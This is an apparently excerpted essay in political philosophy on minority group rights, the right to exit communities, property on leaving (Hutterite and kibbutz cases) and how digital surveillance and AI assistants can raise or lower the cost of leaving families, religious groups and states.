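According to Spinner-Halev, Shachar separates family law's role in deciding who is a member of the group from its role in distributing rights and duties, such as those over property. She proposes that the group control membership and the state regulate parts of the distribution. In the Martinez case, the tribe could still refuse to admit Audrey but should give her educational or other loans. In a Jewish divorce in Israel, the rabbinical court would decide on the divorce and the state on the property. Shachar expects that women with secure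 property would also gain influence inside their communities.

Spinner-Halev doubts that this would do enough. Audrey would have more money but would still have to leave the tribe or live in it as an outsider. A Jewish wife in Israel would still need a religious divorce, and her husband might be less willing to grant one if it cost him more. Spinner-Halev is right that the proposal would leave these problems in place, but undervalues the money. With a loan, Audrey could secure things she cannot secure now, even if membership is not one of them.

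The Shah Bano ruling resembled Shachar's proposal, though the judges did not present it that way. They let the divorce stand and ordered the husband to pay maintenance. The community's reaction suggests that dividing authority does not bring peace if the minority distrusts whoever divides it. But the case is an imperfect test, because the judges also interpreted the Koran and called for an end to separate family laws.

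Under joint governance, an AI system might answer to leaders on some matters and to individual members on others. The leaders could direct how it keeps the membership roll and plans festivals. Each member would control her own savings, medical records and private messages, and could take a complaint to someone outside the group. This division would need constant attention, because a membership roll that seems to concern only the group affects who gets property once the AI uses it to allocate houses.

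### Holding back where the group has been oppressed

Spinner-Halev thinks both the enforcers and Shachar pay too little attention to who does the enforcing. He counts a group as oppressed if its members face violations of their basic freedoms, severely reduced economic opportunities or heavy discrimination because they belong to it. He thinks a state that has taken part in such oppression, or failed to stop it, should usually not impose reforms on the group, even good ones. He argues that it is unjust for a state that has mistreated a people for generations to then override their rules for their own good. He also argues that the reforms may fail, because people whose identity is under attack often hold on to it more firmly.

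Egypt's experience supports his point that it matters who makes a reform. The mostly Muslim legislature there changed Muslim divorce law in favour of women, with the agreement of some clergy and little protest. A mostly Hindu parliament in India or a mostly Jewish one in Israel would have met far more resistance to the same changes. His evidence of harm is less convincing as an argument against modest reforms, because it comes mainly from attempts to assimilate indigenous peoples, in which governments took children from their parents and banned languages. Ordering a man to pay maintenance to his divorced wife is much less intrusive.

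The philosopher Martha Nussbaum asked how a group's sad history could justify denying rights to its members. Spinner-Halev answers that it does not, but that it limits what the former oppressor may do about the denial. He would still allow intervention when a group denies its members physical security or subsistence. He sets such a low standard for Native American tribes partly because unhappy members can leave, which he considers much easier than leaving a country. Indian and Israeli Muslims cannot easily leave their family law.

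He proposes that, for them, the state stop choosing who interprets religious law and give the task to representatives accountable to the whole community. He also wants the state to educate girls, help women find work and perhaps fund community organisations that support divorced women. Shah Bano could then have received money without a Hindu-majority state rewriting Muslim law. He concedes that power for the community as a whole is not the same as freedom for each member. A 40 per cent minority that wants a different divorce law can still lose every vote.

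On this argument, an oppressed group's AI should answer to the group, not to a company or government from the dominant society that has built its own norms into the system. But its instructions should come from representatives accountable to all members, including women, and it should still refuse to help starve or injure anyone. A dissenter would have a vote and a guarantee of survival, but this is weak protection, and it depends heavily on nobody using the AI to stop her from leaving.

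### What the state did to make members vulnerable

In several cases the state helped to create the problem, but Zucker thinks the other writers treat it as a bystander deciding whether to step in. Canada's Indian Act of 1869 took Indian status from Indigenous women who married men without it, and the women also lost treaty benefits and permission to live on reserve land. The rule resembles the one in the Martinez case, but it was not a long-standing Indigenous tradition. The same law introduced band councils, local governing bodies that only men could elect.

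Canada abolished the rule in 1985, and a law that came into full force in 2019 removed the remaining differences in how the descendants of men and women were treated. Many women and their children regained their status, but others did not. According to Zucker, many bands, still mostly led by men and short of resources, had refused to take women and their descendants back. In South Africa, colonial courts and officials wrote down a version of customary law that made women permanent minors, unable to own property or sue in their own names. Specialists widely believe that this version exaggerated women's subordination.

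In Israel, the government revived a criminal ban on polygamy among the Bedouin, a traditionally nomadic Arab people, after ignoring the practice for more than sixty years. Zucker argues that if the state is partly responsible for the damage, it should repair its share instead of choosing between punishing the men and doing nothing. She would start with fair access to legal aid and welfare, so that a wife can resist or leave a bad marriage. Her proposal also covers women who reject one practice without leaving the community.

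South Africa's 1998 law on customary marriage comes closer to what she recommends. After public consultations, it kept polygamy legal but gave wives equal rights to property and custody. It also requires a man who wants another wife to ask a court to approve a contract on the family's property. Zucker says such help need not set justice for the group against justice within it. But the South African law took power over divorce from local chiefs, who presumably wanted to keep it. Remedies can reduce the conflict between a group's leaders and its weaker members without ending it. Her argument also gives the state less reason to act where it did not cause the problem.

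Applied to AI, her argument implies that whoever supplies the system is partly responsible for what it does to members. If the Canadian government gave an AI to band councils, it would strengthen institutions that its own law had once put under men's control. It would then also owe the women help outside the councils' control, such as a legal assistant whose conversations the councils could not read. Each woman could decide whether to use it.

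## The right to leave and what makes it real

Spinner-Halev would leave Native American tribes largely alone, partly because unhappy members can go and live elsewhere. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas builds a theory on that possibility. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) describes a free society as a collection of communities that run themselves by their own beliefs and tolerate one another. Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, quotes Kukathas as calling the right to leave the individual's "only fundamental right". In Kukathas's view, any other right either follows from it or is granted by the community.

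### Kukathas's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A group has authority over its members only while they acquiesce in it. Nobody may force a person to join or to remain.
2. A member who is free to leave and stays acquiesces in the group's authority.
3. Outsiders should tolerate an authority in which its members acquiesce, even if they find its rules repugnant.
4. Outsiders should therefore not interfere in a group's internal life as long as its members are free to leave.

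Kukathas considers a member free to leave as long as nobody forces her to stay. This is formal exit. Realistic exit would also require that she knows she can leave, has the means to do it and has somewhere to go. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021) recounts his example of Fatima, a wife and mother in a village who has accepted her role and doesn't want to live anywhere else. Kukathas counts her as free because nobody would stop her from leaving, even if she has no idea that she could.

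He does not deny that people can lose a great deal by leaving, but the Mises Institute's *The Inviolable Conscience* quotes him as saying that "The magnitude of the cost does not affect the freedom". He points out that an employer who raises someone's pay also gives her more to lose by quitting, and has done nothing wrong.

Kukathas requires only formal exit, partly because he puts toleration first. Norton (2021), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, contrasts him with Kymlicka, who bases toleration on autonomy, the capacity to direct one's own life. Kymlicka can therefore refuse to tolerate a group that threatens its members' autonomy. Kukathas replies that many communities do not value autonomy, so a state that enforces it makes people live against their conscience.

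Kukathas also distrusts any central power that would judge communities and equip people to leave them. That power would have to decide how much schooling, money and information a possible leaver needs, then impose its decision on communities that disagree. Baccarini and Perhat report his view that liberals should be reluctant to let the state settle what is morally right in a society with differing ethical standards. One of the epigraphs in his *Liberalism and Multiculturalism* is Hobbes's remark that the greatest liberty of subjects depends on the silence of the law. His worry has some historical basis, since governments that took indigenous children from their parents also claimed to be preparing them for life in the wider society.

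Kukathas accepts this restraint even though he admits that it could allow female genital mutilation and the physical oppression of women to continue in his free society, and that it would leave children at the mercy of their groups. Elsewhere he rules out slavery and physical coercion. Leslie Green notes in *Rights of Exit* (1998) that Kukathas would also hold groups to the liberal ban on "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment", though Green finds nothing in the argument to support it. These statements are hard to reconcile. If a ban on cruelty binds every group, leaving is not a member's only fundamental right.

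### Does staying mean accepting?

Hardly any of Kukathas's critics think that a group may hold an adult by force, so his claim that authority needs acquiescence is the least disputed part of the argument. Parekh objects that a culture is not a voluntary association, since it shapes people long before they can choose. But Kukathas can agree that nobody chose their upbringing. According to Fagan's *Escaping the Cultural Context of Human Rights*, Kukathas is asking who should have authority, not what a good authority would do, and his answer requires only that members have the right to repudiate that authority.

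Kukathas lets leaders keep girls uneducated because the leaders' conscience may require it. Baccarini and Perhat object that conscience may equally require leaders to stop members from leaving, or to stop the neighbouring community from sinning. Respect for conscience alone cannot explain why leaders may deny girls an education but may not do these other things, so Kukathas needs a further reason.

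The claim that staying means acquiescing is much weaker. The philosopher Daniel Weinstock denies that a member's choice to stay shows that the group treats her acceptably. She may stay for a faith, a language and a family that she can't get elsewhere, and still be treated unjustly. If a daughter stays home to nurse her mother, that doesn't mean she agrees that her brothers should inherit the house.

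*Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas 2012) opens with a letter that Raden Adjeng Kartini wrote in Java in 1899. She pondered day and night how to escape her country's moral code, and thought she could break with tradition but not with the parents she loved. Her love for them was not coercion on their part, and no law could have released her from it. This supports Kukathas's view that a strong reason to stay need not make someone unfree, but her attachment to her parents does not mean that she accepted the code.

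Kukathas could answer that Fatima's acquiescence is enough to give her village authority over her, even if she never endorsed anything or made a choice. That saves the premise, but it leaves outsiders with less reason to stay away, because they can infer almost nothing from such acquiescence about whether a member wants help. Fagan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who argues that consent does not legitimate an arrangement when it reflects a lack of capacity or opportunity to do anything else. Fagan's later article, *Cultural Harm and Engaging the Limits of a Right to Cultural Identity* (2017), applies this to domestic abuse, where a woman who does not openly oppose her situation may still not accept it.

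An AI that manages a community could easily mistake a lack of departures for consent. If no one has left in ten years, the members may be content, or they may have no way out. This is an inference from the argument about consent, and no experiment seems to have tested it.

### Having the right and being able to use it

Okin's article *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) makes the best-known case that a formal right to leave is not enough. She argues that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to, and that the same practices cause both problems. Girls have the same legal right to leave as their brothers but a much smaller chance of using it. A group that keeps girls out of school gives them a reason to leave and denies them the knowledge and earning power they would need to do so. Early marriage ties a young woman to a husband and children before she can consider another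 life. An upbringing that teaches girls to defer to men leaves them with less confidence to defy anyone.

If Okin is right, many of the people who remain in a strict community would have left if they had been better educated, so a low departure rate is the weakest evidence that members want to stay in the communities that treat them worst. Her argument does not show that every traditional upbringing has this effect, and the Californian school study that Spinner-Halev cites suggests that some do not.

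Fagan also distinguishes having the right to leave from being able to use it. He lists three ways a culture can constrain its members. It may forbid the option a woman wants. It may allow the option but attach a bad consequence, such as banishment. Or it may allow the option, but by taking it she would lose much of her sense of who she is. He thinks the usual accounts of exit deal with prohibitions and penalties but overlook identity.

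Fagan's evidence comes from Sawitri Saharso's study of married Hindustani women in the Netherlands. They can divorce under the same law as everyone else, but they had generally learned to obey their husbands unconditionally and to believe that marriage makes a woman mature, and their parents often could not take them back without disgrace. Fagan also quotes a Hindu woman from another study, who killed her husband after ten years of physical abuse and who described her culture as blood running through every vein in her body.

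Kukathas answers that people's freedom depends on whether they may act on the preferences they have, not on what those preferences are or how they came by them. Fagan does not claim that culture wholly determines anyone, and he acknowledges that many people leave and do well. But his examples are better evidence that penalties keep people from leaving than that identity is a separate constraint. The women in the Netherlands faced disgrace and had no home to return to, which would be enough to keep many people in a bad marriage whatever they thought of themselves. The woman who spoke of blood in her veins also called the honour she had to uphold "false", so she could judge her culture with some detachment.

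Baccarini and Perhat avoid the dispute about identity by imagining an unhappy woman, Meliha, who lives in a closed community. She decides little except what to cook and when to clean, and she finds the community's values outrageous. She stays because she does not know that other communities exist. Nobody coerces her, so by Kukathas's standard she is free to leave, yet she lives every day against her conscience. Learning about the outside world would do her little good if the journey would probably kill her and she had no skills to live on when she arrived.

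The example of the employer's pay rise does not cover Meliha's case. An employee who turns down a rise goes back to an ordinary job market, but Meliha's alternatives are all miserable because of how the community has treated her.

Kukathas also replies that respect for conscience must include respect for people who reject freedom of conscience. The majority's wish to preserve the group therefore counts too, and where the two sides cannot agree, they should separate. Baccarini and Perhat answer that the majority is then making a different claim, to a right to decide how other people live. They add that people who are able to leave don't have to, so a woman who has had a good education is still free to choose Fatima's life.

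Baccarini and Perhat use an argument from Brian Barry to answer the objection that the idea of a decent alternative is itself a product of one culture. Barry thought that pain, hunger, captivity and disease are bad everywhere. When vaccination ended smallpox in India, some academics regretted that the goddess Sittala Devi had lost her purpose. But her worshippers had turned to her for protection from smallpox, so they evidently wanted to be healthy too.

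Baccarini and Perhat also imagine a judge, Meghan, who convicts someone in good conscience after an intelligence agency has hidden part of the evidence from her. They say she has acted on the agency's conscience rather than her own. They do not discuss AI, but this case fits it better than their others do. A rule against physically stopping members from leaving would not prevent a community's leaders from setting its AI assistant to mention only crime and loneliness when members ask about the outside world. A member who relies on that assistant may decide to stay after careful thought and still not have made up her own mind.

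Kukathas's worry about who would equip the leavers remains. Michael Otsuka, a political philosopher, proposed an archipelago in which even theocratic communities must educate their young people well enough to leave. Baccarini and Perhat doubt that leaders would comply, since members who can leave threaten the community's survival. They conclude that a constitutional state has to enforce this requirement. Constitutional states can also go wrong, and they mention Hungary and Poland, but a government that abuses its power in such a state violates its own constitution, which its opponents can appeal to. This is a reasonable answer where courts are independent, but it does little for a minority that the courts have never treated well.

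### What the right can justify

Churches, families and universities restrict people in ways that would be plainly unjust coming from a state. Green observes that people who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". But citizens can often leave their country too, and few people think a right to emigrate would entitle a government to abolish free speech.

Green therefore asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a state that members need no other rights. He agrees with Kukathas that people may freely take on large risks, but says that this misses the point. The answer to his question is obviously yes for a chess club, but much less clear for a colony that owns everything its members use. The Hutterites, a Christian group who hold property in common, expelled two members who then sued for a share of the assets. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused their claim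 out of respect for the group's religious autonomy, which may have left them worse off than an emigrant who keeps her bank account.

The right to leave can justify a good deal, such as a dress code or long services, in groups that people can leave without losing much. It justifies less as the group takes up more of a member's life. In the communities that most concern liberals, it cannot replace a fair hearing or protection against violence.

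### Somewhere to go

Kukathas concedes more about the need for somewhere to go than about the burdens of leaving. In *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, Ben-Porath (2010) quotes him as saying that the most important condition for a substantive freedom to leave is a wider society open to those who want to go. She argues that leavers also need help finding their place in that society.

Ben-Porath's main examples come from the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. A polygamous community needs fewer young men than young women. Some of the young men known as "lost boys" left the sect by choice, and its leader sent others away. Many of them ended up without work or abusing drugs. Ben-Porath suspects that stories like these discourage other boys from leaving, so a bare right of exit may even keep people in.

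Ben-Porath thinks the state should stop abuse inside such groups, as it would anywhere, but not make the groups change their schooling or property rules to make leaving easier. It should instead focus on what she calls entrance paths. Utah, for example, has a law that lets some homeless and runaway minors act as legal adults, so they can take a job or see a doctor without a guardian. Community colleges could seek out former members. When the US Supreme Court exempted Amish children from the last two years of compulsory school, Wisconsin could have set up a fund for adults who later struggled to find work. Spinner-Halev wanted the Hutterites to save a few thousand dollars for each person who leaves. Ben-Porath thinks the public should pay, because the majority gains a new member and the group loses one.

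Ben-Porath's proposal partly answers Kukathas's distrust of the state, because the state would act mostly outside the community. But it leaves out people who never get as far as leaving. A college place is no use to Meliha, who does not know that colleges exist, and Ben-Porath rejects the demand that the state ensure all children learn that they can leave. Her proposal works best for someone like Franky, one of the lost boys, who lost his faith in his late teens and left on his own initiative.

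The need for a destination is especially clear for gay and lesbian members whose group gives them no place, a case the political theorist Jacob Levy has examined. A woman who dislikes her community's marriage rules may still find a husband she can live with. But a gay man in a community that recognises only marriage between men and women has no acceptable role there, however gently people treat him. He also cannot count on relatives for guidance, since they may never have known anyone openly gay. He needs to be able to find people elsewhere who will accept him.

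Levy holds, in Ben-Porath's paraphrase, that a culture people could leave without losing anything is not really a culture. A state that tried to prevent every such loss would have to remove whatever makes membership worth having.

### Why exit protects people who stay

Kukathas calls Fatima free because she has no wish to go. Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would ask what happens if her husband changes. In their view, people are free when nobody has arbitrary power over them, meaning power that can be used against them at will. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the kindness can end at any moment. Similarly, a wife who would be destitute without her husband depends on his good will even if he has never mistreated her.

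If a woman could leave her partner and live decently, he would risk losing her by treating her badly. As long as he knows this, she is safer even if she never leaves. The political theorist Robert Taylor has developed this idea into a case for policies that make it easier to leave, in markets as well as in families. Unemployment insurance, for instance, also protects workers who never claim it, because it gives their employer less power over them.

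A legal right to leave does little by itself to make a community's elders listen to a dissenting member. If they know that she could not survive outside, they lose nothing by ignoring her.

But making exit easier for everyone can backfire. Where women can hardly find work and the state pays no benefits, a law that lets either spouse leave without further obligation makes the husband freer and the wife more dependent. A rich member who can take half of a community's money with him may be able to dictate its rules. Some laws therefore restrict the stronger side. Swedish law, for example, reserves at least half of a parent's estate for the children, including adult children left out of the will, so parents cannot completely disinherit a son who converts to another religion.

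### Leaving a country

The right to leave a country is part of international law. Under Article 13(2) of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), everyone has the right to leave any country, including their own, and to return to their country. Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) makes the right to leave binding on the states that have joined the Covenant, which is a treaty, unlike the Declaration. These states may restrict the right only by law, only where necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights and freedoms of others, and only in ways consistent with the other rights in the Covenant.

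These grounds are broad enough for a government to abuse. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, tried to narrow them in a general comment in 1999. It held that the right to leave includes a right to the necessary travel documents, because a state can trap people by refusing them passports. It also held that restrictions need precise criteria and must not give officials unlimited discretion. The comment does not discuss AI, but a government that let an AI decide who may travel, based on a loyalty score nobody could explain, would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

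Some restrictions have defenders. The philosopher Gillian Brock has argued that poor countries may, under certain conditions, require graduates such as doctors to serve at home for a time before they emigrate. The Migration Policy Centre (2023) describes Patti Lenard's argument that states do not breach the Covenant when they forbid their citizens, sometimes only women, to take temporary jobs in countries where they are vulnerable to abuse. Her reason is that such a ban closes only one destination. That may be right as a reading of the law, but a woman who could get a visa only for that country would be unable to leave.

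The larger gap in the law is that no state has a general duty to admit foreigners, even though states must let people leave and, under the Covenant, may not arbitrarily keep their own citizens from returning. States that have accepted refugee law may not send refugees back to face persecution, but a citizen who rejects her government's aims without being persecuted will usually not qualify as a refugee. A person who leaves a religious community in Canada still has the right to live in Canada, but one who leaves her country may have no right to live anywhere else. A government therefore has even less justification than a church for telling dissenters that they could have left.

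### When exit is realistic

Leaving usually takes several steps, and a member who fails at any one of them can't leave. Suppose she has to learn of a place to go, raise the money, get there and find a way to live, and has an independent 80 per cent chance of managing each step. Her chance of managing all four is $0.8^4$, or about 41 per cent. The goal-based count with $\zeta = 2$ squares that chance, so her route counts as $0.41^2$, or about a sixth of a reliable option. If she has no chance of managing one of the steps, the route counts for nothing, however much help she gets with the rest.

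The arguments above suggest that an adult's exit is realistic when:

- nobody holds her by force or threats, and someone outside the group will step in if anyone tries;
- she knows that she may leave, and has honest information about at least one alternative from a source that the group does not control;
- she has had enough education to judge her situation and to support herself elsewhere;
- she has the money and the documents to get away and to live through the first months;
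- a community or a country will take her in, and people there will help her to settle;
- she can count on all of this in later years too, even if the group's leaders turn against her.

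## What leaving costs and how technology changes the price

Even members who can realistically leave will usually lose something by leaving. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Brian Barry sorts these losses into three kinds because he thinks the state should respond to each differently.

Intrinsic costs come with leaving itself. A woman who leaves the Catholic Church can no longer take part in its worship as a Catholic, and no government could restore that. Associative costs follow from other people's freedom to avoid her. Old friends may stop inviting her, and her brother may skip her wedding. This can hurt more than a fine, but the state could prevent it only by forcing people to spend time with her. External costs are those the group has no right to impose. The state can step in if the elders keep her wages or an employer sacks her for changing her faith.

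Barry tolerates illiberal rules only in groups that members can leave without losing too much, so it matters a lot which losses count as external. In *Liberalism and Membership*, Mitnick quotes Barry's view that a society owes people the opportunity to change their minds about religion, and that this takes more than having no laws against apostasy. Mitnick complains that Barry treats religious attachments too much like tastes, when they are part of who a person is. If Mitnick is right, the intrinsic costs may be the greatest of the three, although the state still can't remove them.

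Shunning is hard to classify in Barry's scheme. In *Lakeside Colony v. Hofer* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada described the Hutterite practice as ranging from making a person eat and worship alone to complete avoidance by the community. Each member who declines to eat with a shunned man is exercising her own freedom. But if he sells eggs, all his customers belong to the church, and the elders order them to stop buying, he loses his living even though each refusal is lawful. The scheme gives no obvious point at which the cost stops being associative and becomes external. Later research has not settled the question. *Religious Exit Costs* (2025) finds little systematic theorising about the forms such costs take.

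### The Hutterites who left with nothing

In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), two Hutterites who had worked in their colony for years lost their claim to a share of its assets. The colony had expelled them for joining another church. The Court of Appeal's *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975), a Canadian tax case about Hutterite communities, quotes the Supreme Court majority's view in *Hofer* that the colony was "an arm of the church" and that no member was entitled to its profits. Following the same logic, the Court of Appeal held that members owed no tax on a share of the profits, only on the subsistence they received.

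If the men had a fair claim to part of the property, their loss was an external cost, because the colony was keeping something that belonged to them, as an employer does when it withholds wages. Justice Pigeon, who dissented, argued that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion. He thought a church could not make rules that in effect took that freedom from its members, and that having to leave with nothing made it almost impossible for a Hutterite to exercise it.

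The colony's defenders can answer that the loss was part of the religion. Hutterite faith requires members to hold property in common, so a member who could withdraw a share would have been living under a different religion. Paying those who leave could also hurt those who stay, because a colony's wealth is mostly land, buildings and machines. If ten of a hundred members left with equal shares, the rest might have to sell a tenth of it.

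The defence is a better argument for the colony owning everything while people live there than for it keeping everything when they leave, because the colony could pay someone who has left without any remaining Hutterite owning anything. It could also avoid selling land by paying in instalments, or by paying enough for a first year outside. The best reading is probably that common ownership was part of the faith, and that sending the men away penniless was an external cost that the court should have reduced.

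In the 1992 case, the Court refused to enforce the colony's expulsion of Daniel Hofer Sr. because he had not had proper notice or a chance to answer. The ruling gave members some protection against hasty expulsion, but it does not help a member who wants to leave and needs money to do so.

### How kibbutzim held their most productive members

Israeli kibbutzim provide better data on how common property affects departures. The first of these voluntary communities was founded in 1910, and virtually all of them shared income equally for most of the twentieth century. In 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members. The bylaws required members to hand over their income and assets, and members did not own even their homes. They were free to leave, but could not take a share of the common property with them.

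Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, treats the kibbutz as a form of insurance. Young people join before they know who will turn out to be skilled, healthy or lucky. Equal sharing then protects the ones who do badly, at the expense of the ones who do well. The trouble is that the second group can leave once they know. If $\bar{y}$ is what the average member produces, $r$ is what each gets from the common property, and $w$ is what a given member could earn outside, she gains financially by staying only if

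$$\bar{y} + r \ge w.$$

Suppose half the members each produce 120 a year, the other half each produce 60, and all of them could earn outside what they produce inside. The common property (houses, factories, the dining hall) is worth 35 a year to each member until a crisis cuts that to 10.

| | More productive member gets | Less productive member gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing before the crisis | 125 | 125 |
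| Equal sharing after the crisis | 100 | 100 |
| The more productive half leaves | 120 outside | 80 |
| The more productive half stays for market pay | 120 | 80 |

Before the crisis, the productive members do slightly better by staying. Afterwards, they would gain 20 by leaving, so economic incentives alone can no longer sustain equal sharing. In this example, the others end up with 80 whether the productive half leaves or is paid just enough to stay, so the threat of leaving is enough to end equality.

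In the late 1980s, a government programme against inflation left kibbutzim with less wealth than they had expected, and some fared much worse than others. New regulation also stopped them from borrowing from one another. Over 20 per cent of members left their kibbutz between 1983 and 1995. Abramitzky found that leavers were more educated and skilled than stayers, and that during the period when all kibbutzim still shared equally, the wealthier ones lost fewer people. The wealthier kibbutzim also later stayed more equal, while others introduced changes ranging from small pay differences to arrangements close to those of ordinary capitalist neighbourhoods.

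Socialist ideology also helped preserve equality, but it explained less of the variation than wealth did and did not significantly affect how many people left. Group size made no difference to equality. In *Brain Drain and Adverse Selection*, an earlier paper that followed individuals from one census to the next, Abramitzky (2004) also found that people who entered kibbutzim were adversely selected, meaning roughly that they had weaker earning prospects than similar people who stayed outside.

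A review of *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, Abramitzky's later book, cautions against generalising from these 1983–1995 results to the movement's much longer history. The data also do not show that departures alone ended equal sharing, since the loss of wealth drove both.

The most useful finding for dissenters is that more skilled people were more likely to leave, since skill has little to do with how badly a group treats someone. A talented engineer who was bored could leave more easily than an unhappy laundry worker.

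The insurance argument is also the best defence of the Hutterites' rule. Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report* quotes Abramitzky's remark that leavers can take their brain with them but not their house. If they could take a full share, members who discovered that they were productive would have even more reason to go, and less would be left for the sick. It would be like getting back years of fire insurance premiums because the house had never burned down. But children born on a kibbutz or a colony never chose this insurance, and the colony expelled the Hofers over religion. The argument therefore supports a smaller payout for a member who leaves for a better salary, but not giving nothing to one expelled for her beliefs.

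### Watching a member prepare to leave

Shared property made it harder for members to leave a kibbutz. Phones and databases let a family or community use information to make leaving harder too, often without any AI.

Freed and colleagues (2018), in *A Stalker's Paradise*, interviewed 89 people, including survivors of partner abuse and professionals who help them. Many of the methods the interviewees described were technically simple. The abuser logged in to an account with a password he knew, used the ordinary settings of a phone he had bought, or installed a ready-made spying app. A parent who owns the family phone contract can often do the same to an adult daughter. The interviews show how such control works, but they cannot show how common it is.

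An AI could make it practical for a community to monitor every member closely. Suppose a community of 500 people runs all its messages through its own system, and each person sends 40 a day. Reading those 20,000 messages at ten seconds each would take about 56 hours a day, or seven people working full time every day of the year. Few communities would pay for that, and they would probably learn more from gossip. A language model could read everything cheaply and identify the member who has looked at flats in another town, asked for her birth certificate and started saving money.

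Monitoring could greatly reduce her chance of getting out. In the earlier example, a member who had an 80 per cent chance of completing each of four steps had about a 41 per cent chance of leaving. If monitoring adds a 30 per cent chance at each step that someone notices and stops her, her chance per step falls to $0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$, and her overall chance to $0.56^4$, or about 10 per cent. On the goal-based count, her route drops from a sixth of a reliable option to about a hundredth. These numbers are invented, and no published study seems to have measured how often AI monitoring has stopped people from leaving a family or a religious community.

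A community can also make leaving harder without reading any of a member's records. If it holds her bank account, medical file, school certificates and address book, she has to ask for them before she goes, which reveals her plan. Keeping paper certificates in an elder's office had the same effect, but people now need online accounts for much more of everyday life, and an administrator can cut off access faster.

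### Permission to travel

Saudi Arabia is the clearest example of a government lending its technology to the head of a family. Before August 2019, a Saudi woman needed a male guardian's permission to get a passport or travel abroad. Her guardian was usually her father or husband, but could be her brother or even her son. Absher, an app run by the Interior Ministry, let the guardian give or withdraw that permission on his phone. He could limit it to certain dates or a number of journeys, and the system could text him when she used her passport at the border.

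The rule requiring a guardian's permission to travel predated Absher, and guardians had previously signed paper forms. The app, which also handles driving licences and traffic fines, made it easier for strict guardians to refuse permission and monitor women, and it saved relaxed guardians a trip to a government office. Some women escaped by getting hold of their guardian's phone and granting themselves permission. None of this required AI. Absher was a front end to a government database, and border officers enforced the rule by checking that database.

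The 2019 reform let women register births, marriages and divorces, and let Saudi citizens aged 21 and over obtain a passport and travel without a guardian's consent. The travel change removed the legal basis for adult women's travel permissions, so it did far more than changing the app's settings could have. But Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that guardians could still report women to the police as absent or disobedient, which could lead to arrest or a forced return home. Under the personal status law of 2022, a wife can also lose her husband's financial support if she refuses, without a legitimate excuse, to live or travel with him.

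States themselves also stop people from leaving. An exit ban is an official order that bars a named person from crossing the border. Reuters found in 2023 that the number of cases mentioning exit bans in a Chinese court database had risen about eightfold between 2016 and 2022. Many of these cases concerned civil disputes such as unpaid debts, so the figure is not a count of dissenters, and the rise may partly reflect which cases the courts chose to publish. Some governments also impose exit bans on the relatives of people they want to pressure. A person's mother or brother then bears part of the burden of her departure, which is an external cost by any reasonable reading of Barry.

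A ban of this kind needs only a list and a passport scanner. AI would matter more for deciding whom to put on the list. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned a user who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to give early warning of Uyghurs' movements. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. The request is not evidence that the system was built or would have worked.

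### After the border

Some governments try to silence people even after they have settled in another country, a practice known as transnational repression. Freedom House, an American research organisation, counted 1,219 physical incidents between 2014 and 2024, committed by 48 governments in 103 countries. These include killings, abductions, detentions and unlawful deportations. The count leaves out incidents that never came to light, as well as threats made online or to relatives at home, which are probably much more common.

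Most of the methods in the count are old. A government that wants someone back can ask a friendly police force to arrest her. But watching thousands of emigrants used to require informers who spoke their languages and knew where they met. Language models make it easier to collect, translate and sort what emigrants post. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a tool meant to monitor social media posts about protests in Western countries. According to the tool's promotional material, its reports went to Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

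The evidence for AI is therefore much thinner than the evidence for control by digital means generally.

| Way of raising the price | What does most of the work | What AI has been shown to do |
|---|---|---|
| A partner or parent watches a phone | Passwords, account settings, ready-made apps | Little; it could read far more messages |
| A guardian refuses permission to travel | A law, a database and border checks | Nothing in the case of Absher |
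| A state bans a person from leaving | A list and a passport scanner | Users have asked for help designing prediction systems |
| A state pursues emigrants | Police, agents, pressure on relatives | Help with writing code for monitoring tools |

A rule about AI alone would leave most of these obstacles to leaving in place, because the older tools already work well. For example, a ban on AI in border control would not have helped a Saudi woman leave the country in 2018.

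### Help for someone who wants to go

AI could also make leaving easier. A woman who speaks only her community's language could use it to read a rental contract, find out whether she can keep her children, or write her first job application. She could ask at night, without having to find a lawyer who doesn't know her husband's relatives.

The best evidence concerns job applications. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) reports an experiment with nearly half a million jobseekers on an online labour market. Software suggested corrections to the English in some of their CVs, and the jobseekers who got this help were about 8 per cent more likely to be hired. The effect is believable because the experiment was large and randomised, but it is modest. If a former member had a 50 per cent chance of finding work, an 8 per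 cent increase would raise it to 54 per cent. The experiment also covered only people who already had internet access and were free to take a job.

Chien and Kim (2024), in *Generative AI and Legal Aid*, gave legal aid workers in the United States access to AI tools, and about nine in ten participants said they became more productive. That would help people leaving a group if it shortened waiting lists for legal aid, but the study relied on the workers' own reports and did not track whether clients won more cases.

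The news site Rest of World reported in 2023 that translation software had changed "I" to "we" in an Afghan woman's asylum statement, so that it no longer matched her interview, and her claim failed. Newer systems translate better, but an applicant still can't check a text in a language she doesn't read.

This help is worth little to her unless it is private. A divorced friend's spare phone may be more useful than the most capable assistant on the family account. No study appears to have tested whether access to an AI assistant makes members of closed communities or controlling families more likely to leave, or leaves them better off when they do. For now, the argument that AI makes leaving easier has to rest on evidence about people who face fewer obstacles.

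### When the group keeps the assistant

A shared AI adds to what a member loses by leaving. Suppose Miriam has belonged for ten years to a community whose assistant handles everyone's appointments, money, health records and contact with officials. It has records of which medicine made her ill and how she likes to explain her work to customers. When she leaves, she loses the assistant, its memory of her and any services she can reach only through it. The community keeps her messages, her medical history and ten years of her corrections to the assistant.

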